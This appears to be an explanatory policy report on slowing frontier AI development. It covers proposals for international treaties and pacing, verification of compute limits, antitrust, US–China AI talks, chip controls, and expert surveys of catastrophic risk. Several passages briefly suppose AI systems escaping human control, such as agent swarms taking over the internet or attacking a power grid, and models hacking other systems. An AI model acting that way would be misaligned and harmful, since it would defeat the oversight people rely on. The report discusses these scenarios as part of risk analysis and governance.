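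Any rule based on the best current practice is easiest to follow for the company that already follows that practice, so a rule isn't bad just because it gives Anthropic an advantage. Karpf makes a stronger point when he asks who should write the rules. Anthropic set conditions for a pause in its own policy and then removed them before they became burdensome, which supports his concern.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. For example, it held back the first Claude, delayed training in November, and lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on military use. It also says it lost several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and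 that in some cases it had less choice than it seemed.

These sacrifices count against the idea that competition forces every company to do whatever is most profitable. But Anthropic remained at or near the frontier after each one. Some may have helped it, because a reputation for principle attracts staff and customers, as Amodei's theory predicts. A harder test would be a precaution that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, and the evidence from February 2026 suggests that the company is unwilling to commit to one in advance.

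Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public make this more pressing. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. On paper, an independent trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect most of those directors. OpenAI's nonprofit board used similar power to fire the chief executive in November 2023, but reinstated him within five days under pressure from employees and investors who wanted the company to carry on.

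## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

A company that makes a safety promise alone can lose business to rivals that made none, so a close race gives it a reason to drop the promise. An agreement that also bound its rivals would remove much of that reason. People who argue that careful developers should build powerful AI usually assume that no such agreement is available, and that a developer can therefore only build the technology or leave it to others.

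### What an agreement would need

The parties need a limit they can measure. A promise to "develop AI safely" is not enough, because each side would judge itself safe. The computation used to train a model is easier to measure. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a treaty could ban any training run above a given number.

Rivals also need a way to check compliance. Governments could keep a register of AI chips, inspect data centres or place evaluators inside companies. A register might show that chips have gone missing, but probably only someone inside a company would learn that its researchers can now do the same training with a tenth of the chips.

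A heavy penalty can make up for imperfect checks. Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating in secret and loses 5 if others find out. It can then expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least two in three. If it would lose 40 instead, a chance above one in five is enough to deter it, provided it believes the others would impose the penalty.

Inspectors also have to discover cheating before the cheat has won. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. That gave other governments time to notice and respond. An AI agreement could similarly keep unmonitored chips so scarce that a secret project would take longer to succeed than inspectors would need to find it. But the country under inspection also takes the risk that the other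 side will leave the deal even if it complies. America left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

Finally, an agreement must benefit both the stronger and the weaker party. Freezing every country where it stood would keep China six months or more behind America. A common ceiling above China's current level would let China catch up, and America would lose its lead. Each government would want something in return, such as access to the other's existing AI or a close look at what the other is building.

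### The main proposals

Amodei wants companies to act first and governments to follow. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, wants America to pause and then negotiate a slowdown with China, and calls one version of that deal Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares also work at the institute.

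In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that countries can restrain one another without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to letting one country dominate the others.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What happens if someone cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Companies, then democratic governments, then China | Evaluators report it, and under his proposed law the government could block the model |
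| Plan A | America and China | America could go back to racing, as slowly as it can without losing |
| The draft treaty | America and China, then nearly every other country | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody, but each side must believe the other's threat | Rivals hack or attack the project |

### Amodei's steps and principles

Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, he asks every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying any later commitment. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he names China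 as the partner for the third step and says America should keep its export controls in the meantime.

The same essay proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss its own.

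Another principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Amodei doesn't want to ban recursive self-improvement entirely, since companies have used AI for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He would also let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

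Lifland supports much of this but thinks it would gain too little time. His group used its forecasting model to estimate how much several measures would delay AI that can do all AI research by itself and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
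| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and the first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and a company that delays one training run can use the time to find ways to improve the next. The absolute figures depend on a speculative model whose makers want a longer slowdown, but the reasoning behind the comparison is sound.

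### A deal with China first

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and believes this would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment. But the best American laboratories lead the best Chinese ones by only six to nine months. Unless America greatly extends that lead, his plan seems to need China's cooperation, although cooperation comes last on his list.

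Because Lifland expects the safety work to need many years, the deal with China is his main goal. Under his plan, America would pause first and negotiate afterwards. If the talks failed and China kept racing, America would turn to a fallback the group calls Plan B, resuming development slowly while trying to slow China down. It would presumably do the same if China signed and then cheated. A known fallback makes cheating less attractive, but Chinese officials may wonder whether America was ever sincere if it is so ready to resume.

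Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Inspectors could in principle measure computing power, whereas Amodei's capability thresholds require someone to decide whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic cited unclear test results as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause. A cap is cruder because it also slows harmless research, and companies would look for ways to do more with the computing power they had left. But a cap would be easier to defend in negotiations with a distrustful rival, who would have little reason to accept an American judgement that an American model was safe.

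### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say might take decades. America and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Other countries could get security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and might face sanctions if they didn't. The treaty has to cover nearly every country because, in their estimate, if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only around six months. A deal between America and China alone would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up.

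The draft has two limits.

| Computing power used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

People could keep using today's AI, but the ban would cover even new models smaller than many existing ones. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

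A low limit makes inspection harder. A hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, running at half their published peak speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about seven weeks. Inspectors would have to track groups of that size as well as the enormous, well-known data centres.

The treaty also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. America has restricted information about nuclear weapon design since 1946, but AI research is spread across many more universities and companies, and much of it has harmless uses. Policing it would seriously restrict scientific freedom.

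Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, America would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They believe the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but fewer than the current race does. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so their appendices include a staged version that begins with smaller measures.

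### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would first spy on the project and then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack the cooling system of the project's data centre or the power plants that supply it, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists, and want countries to make it more stable by agreeing on the order of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

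This protects the weaker party well, since a country that is behind in AI can still be good at hacking. It also doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Schmidt had opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would benefit China, yet he was prepared to accept a balance in which China could block an American breakthrough.

The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A government can detect a nuclear test, but it might miss the decisive step in AI, which could be a new training method used inside an ordinary data centre. A government that had to guess might attack a project that posed no danger, and bombing a data centre could start the war that Rendall and colleagues worry about.

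Sabotage has also tended to delay weapons programmes without ending them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to America and Israel, disabled about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. A sabotaged AI laboratory would probably move its work somewhere harder to find. Deterrence could help enforce a treaty, and the one drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on disruption as a last resort. But deterrence alone doesn't give safety researchers a predictable amount of time.

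### Can inspectors catch a cheat?

Frontier training is easier to monitor than most computing because it requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nearly all the best ones come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A register could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. To find the chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use and short-notice inspections.

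Somebody could still hide a few thousand chips bought before the register began. Smugglers have already moved controlled chips into China, and the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme for years. But chips don't reproduce as germs do, so a hidden stock would fall further behind each year if the coalition controlled new production. A large stock would also need an obvious supply of electricity.

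Inspectors may also struggle to tell what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would begin by distinguishing chips that train a new model from those that run an existing one. But in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and developers train it on the results, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Inspectors could instead approve a list of programs and check that the chips run nothing else. That would be more intrusive and require hardware or software that both countries trusted.

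Neither government will want foreign inspectors near its most valuable computers. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles suggests a partial answer. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. They could X-ray departing containers to check that the missiles inside were a permitted type, not a banned one with a similar first stage, without taking them apart. AI inspectors would likewise need to learn how large a training run was, but not what the model had learned. Engineers have proposed ways to do this, but no pair of rival governments has yet tried them at scale.

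Better training methods are the most serious problem. If training a dangerous model soon takes a hundredth of the computing power it does now, a group too small for inspectors to notice could do it. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could weaken their proposed treaty, so it would also restrict research. These advances are also a reason to start early. Inspectors today would probably find a secret project on the scale of the leading companies, but smaller projects become more dangerous with each year of progress. If a treaty took ten years to negotiate, verification might already be nearly impossible by then.

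### Is it legal for companies to slow down together?

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will require government support. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, has prohibited agreements that restrain trade since 1890. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed among themselves to release better models less often, a court could treat it much like an agreement between oil companies to pump less oil.

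Good intentions are a weak defence for rivals who agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not reopen that question for itself.

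There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's big car companies of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that met in private to agree on what was safe enough could similarly choose the standard that cost them least.

But antitrust law is only an obstacle to private agreements. Congress can limit training runs or require waiting periods for everyone, and companies that obey such a law aren't colluding. They can also lobby for it together. The Defense Production Act offers a faster remedy. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Companies are right that they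 can't simply agree to slow down, but that is a reason to support legislation rather than to race.

### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term.

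The two-page accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of the board should receive their reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

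xAI and Meta, two of the signatories, had done poorly on safety, so the accord could bring them closer to what Anthropic already does. But it creates no legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An agreement to audit models is useful groundwork for an agreement to slow down, but by Basu's summary, this accord encourages the companies to press ahead.

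Meanwhile, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a hotline to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. It also issued a fact sheet about the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next round of talks was due by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

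The Chinese government did not immediately confirm this, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), though Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Seven weeks later the hotline was still a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November Bessent spoke of a channel the countries would establish, and said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. The governments also plan to exchange methods for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

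A hotline could prevent a disaster even though it doesn't limit anyone's AI. If a runaway swarm of foreign AI agents attacked a country's power grid, its government might otherwise think a rival had ordered the attack. America and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. America and China can evidently agree on AI when the commitment requires little of them.

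Britain wants a broader agreement. In 2027 it will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies that includes America and China, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use it to agree a Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

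*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the parliamentary session at which Burnham announced this. Burnham said the experts might work inside the laboratories, and quoted a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne, a Labour MP, asked whether the companies would cooperate, given how much evidence Anthropic had recently redacted from an evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were themselves saying that governments needed to intervene.

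The four guardrails are principles, with no limit on training and no penalty for breaking them. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may make the guardrails more specific. G20 governments decide by consensus, so any one of them could weaken the compact, and their declarations are not legally binding. China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but America and Britain refused to.

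The compact may also come late. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. That is more than 14 months after Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

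By early December 2026, no government had agreed with a rival to limit AI development. The premise that no better course is available describes this situation fairly well, but it is much weaker as a claim about what is possible. The two countries that matter most are talking, and most of the tools for checking a limit on very large training runs already exist in some form. The leading companies also influence whether governments act, so a company that lobbies against binding rules can't then use their absence to justify racing.

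### Do chip controls buy time or deepen the race?

The American government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China in October 2022. It has changed the limits several times since. When Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, the government banned those too in 2023. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip much better than those it had previously offered there, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

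Supporters say the controls give American companies time to be careful. There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei believes America can keep the controls while it negotiates, and they might help the negotiations, since a country that can't easily win a race has more reason to accept a deal.

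Critics think the controls make a deal less likely. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and chips from Chinese factories would be harder to include in an international register than chips from TSMC. Chinese leaders can also take the controls as evidence that America means to stay ahead, whatever it says about safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind but can still win may respond by taking greater risks. After America extended its trade restrictions to more Chinese companies, China retaliated in October 2025 by announcing sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. Three weeks later, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

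Both views can be right about different periods. The controls probably add months to America's lead now but make China more self-sufficient later, so their value depends on how America uses those months. So far it has used little of the time for restraint. Trump rejected a slowdown because America was ahead, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small fraction of the lead. If American companies use the whole lead to go faster, the controls make America more likely to win the race but do little to make the race safer.

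The truce over rare earths suggests that America could offer China chips in exchange for inspections, since chips are among the few things that China wants and America can withhold. Selling the chips outright would be risky, because China would keep them if the deal collapsed. Chips in jointly monitored data centres, perhaps in a third country, would be easier to switch off. The trade would be impossible while the two governments kept export controls out of their talks on AI, as they did in September.

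## How far apart are experts on what AI will do to people and the planet?

How much speed is worth giving up for safety depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that. In the AI industry, "p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% to almost 100%. Some of the gap is real disagreement, but some of it exists because people use "catastrophe" to mean different things, such as a financial loss on the scale of a bad hurricane or the death of everyone on Earth.

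### Expert surveys from 2026

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

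The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no further precautions against AI, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe from four of the risks.

| Risk | No further precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
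| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Even with further precautions, all 24 had at least a 5% chance. The risks overlap, so these figures can't be added together.

The experts estimated that precautions would cut the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two fifths. This suggests that they think competition is easier to control than concentrated power. Different starting figures can't fully explain the gap. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, but competition started lower than concentrated power and fell further. A bigger problem is that the survey didn't specify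 the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the top result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts' threshold for a catastrophe was lower, and an AI-driven financial crash that killed nobody could meet it. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed well under 2,000 people.

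The sample probably overrepresents experts who are worried about AI. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

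The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same group new questions every month or so. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

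In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to imagine two worlds: a "slow" one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

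| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

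The median expert therefore expects faster AI to bring both more danger and better health. Experts also expect uneven gains in wealth. With rapid progress, they predict that rich economies will grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently, and that poorer economies will grow by close to 6%, about as fast as they did in the 2000s. They also see a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

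Forecasters don't expect AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Worldwide life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups predict 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. Some forecasters argued that few people would share in the new wealth, and some feared a "crisis in human purpose".

Most of the 20-fold gap between the Delphi panel's and LEAP's estimates of the danger comes from how each defined it. LEAP's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's was one million deaths. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and said that if it happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. Together those answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

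That is still less than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a single risk, even though LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths, so the Delphi panel does look more pessimistic. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the panel also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and because Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the institute reports medians.

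### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most often quoted figure, a 5% chance of human extinction, comes from an older survey. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but in late 2025 its *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

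Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median researcher gave 10% to "extremely good" outcomes and 5% to "extremely bad" ones such as human extinction.

Answers varied widely around these medians, with 38% of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance and 42% giving them less than 5%. Nearly half of the researchers who were optimistic overall thought there was at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

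The researchers were also split on speed. In 2023, 35% said that slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 39% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. AI researchers as a group therefore did not clearly favor either slower or faster progress.

AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 15% responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased towards alarm. One possible cause is that worried people were more likely to reply, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction.

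AI Impacts found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of AI smarter than people. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions about extinction. The next table compares the answers with those from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022.

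| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| 661 other researchers | Will human inability to control AI cause this? | 10% |
| 655 other researchers | Will AI cause this within 100 years? | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

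The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, yet the median estimate for it was higher. A vivid cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

Questions about timing produced even larger inconsistencies. Researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers who named a year for a 50% chance chose one 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

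*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes the most extreme example, which comes from another study by the institute. People who answered in percentages put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When the researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and mentioned rare events such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

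AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect this large, and that researchers who have thought hard about AI's social impact give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. It also notes that many respondents gave figures of 10% or more, which are unlikely to mean "almost never". These are good reasons to believe that the researchers really were worried, but not to treat 5% as a measurement, like the failure rate of an engine part.

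Researchers can also make errors in reporting the answers. LEAP asked people to predict what share of its panellists would say in 2030 that the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched reality. The institute at first presented the average answers as the probability of each scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a predicted share differs from a probability, since someone who is certain that AI will end up on the border between moderate and rapid might expect half the panel to choose each. The institute corrected its report.

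Who answers can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are more worried than most, but the survey also took place more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal.

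### Forecasters and the public

Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about eight times less likely than the tournament's AI experts did. The superforecasters' record is at least a reason to take them seriously, even though people who are good at predicting elections or wars aren't necessarily good at predicting an event without precedent.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts were less wrong on this question, but one test of mathematical ability is little evidence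 of whether they are also right about extinction.

By 2026, superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median forecast was that AI would outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI to have a positive effect on America over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

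The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in a 2024 survey, published in April 2025. Its figure for experts, 56%, was almost the same as LEAP's, but only 17% of the public expected a positive effect. Pew's figure is the better guide to what Americans think. It questioned 5,410 adults from a randomly selected national panel, and 91% of the panel members it sampled responded. LEAP's public group consists largely of people who had already shown an interest in this kind of research, and weighting their answers by age or education can't correct for that interest. Pew also let people say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and about a third of the public did.

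In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults were still more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. But people can worry about AI without expecting a disaster. In LEAP, the public gave a 35% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, little more than half the experts' figure.

Experts and the public agree on one effect, with about two thirds of each group in LEAP expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

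### From expected extinction to ordinary technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, at one end of the range, expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is at the other end. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate of the probability of doom as 0%.

LeCun's confidence depends on two claims. The first is that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, won't lead to human-level intelligence because they can't learn enough about the physical world from text. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on a different design. The second is that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate, so engineers can give more capable systems safe objectives and improve those systems step by step, as they did with jet engines.

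Progress in 2026 has weakened the first claim. In the *Wave 2* survey, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at most a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by 2030. Another quarter gave it at least 50%. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came out on 20 November 2026, and the next day the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Language models can evidently go much further without a body than many people thought. The proof doesn't show whether they can run a factory, and it has no bearing on LeCun's second claim.

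LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both consider the danger serious. Estimates of that danger can vary even for one person. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton's estimate at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts it at 10–20%. Hinton has given both kinds of figure himself. In 2024 he said his own view was above 50%, but that he lowered it to account for people he respected who were less worried.

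Hinton's main reason is that less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones. The exception he likes to give is a baby controlling its mother, and in August 2025 he suggested that developers try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI. Nobody knows how to do this, but the suggestion shows that he considers disaster avoidable.

Bengio argues that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He blames much of the danger on AI agents that pursue their own goals, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. He said in January 2026 that this research had made him much more optimistic. Such a system could check the plans of other AI, but it would help only if developers chose to use it, and companies currently make their money from agents.

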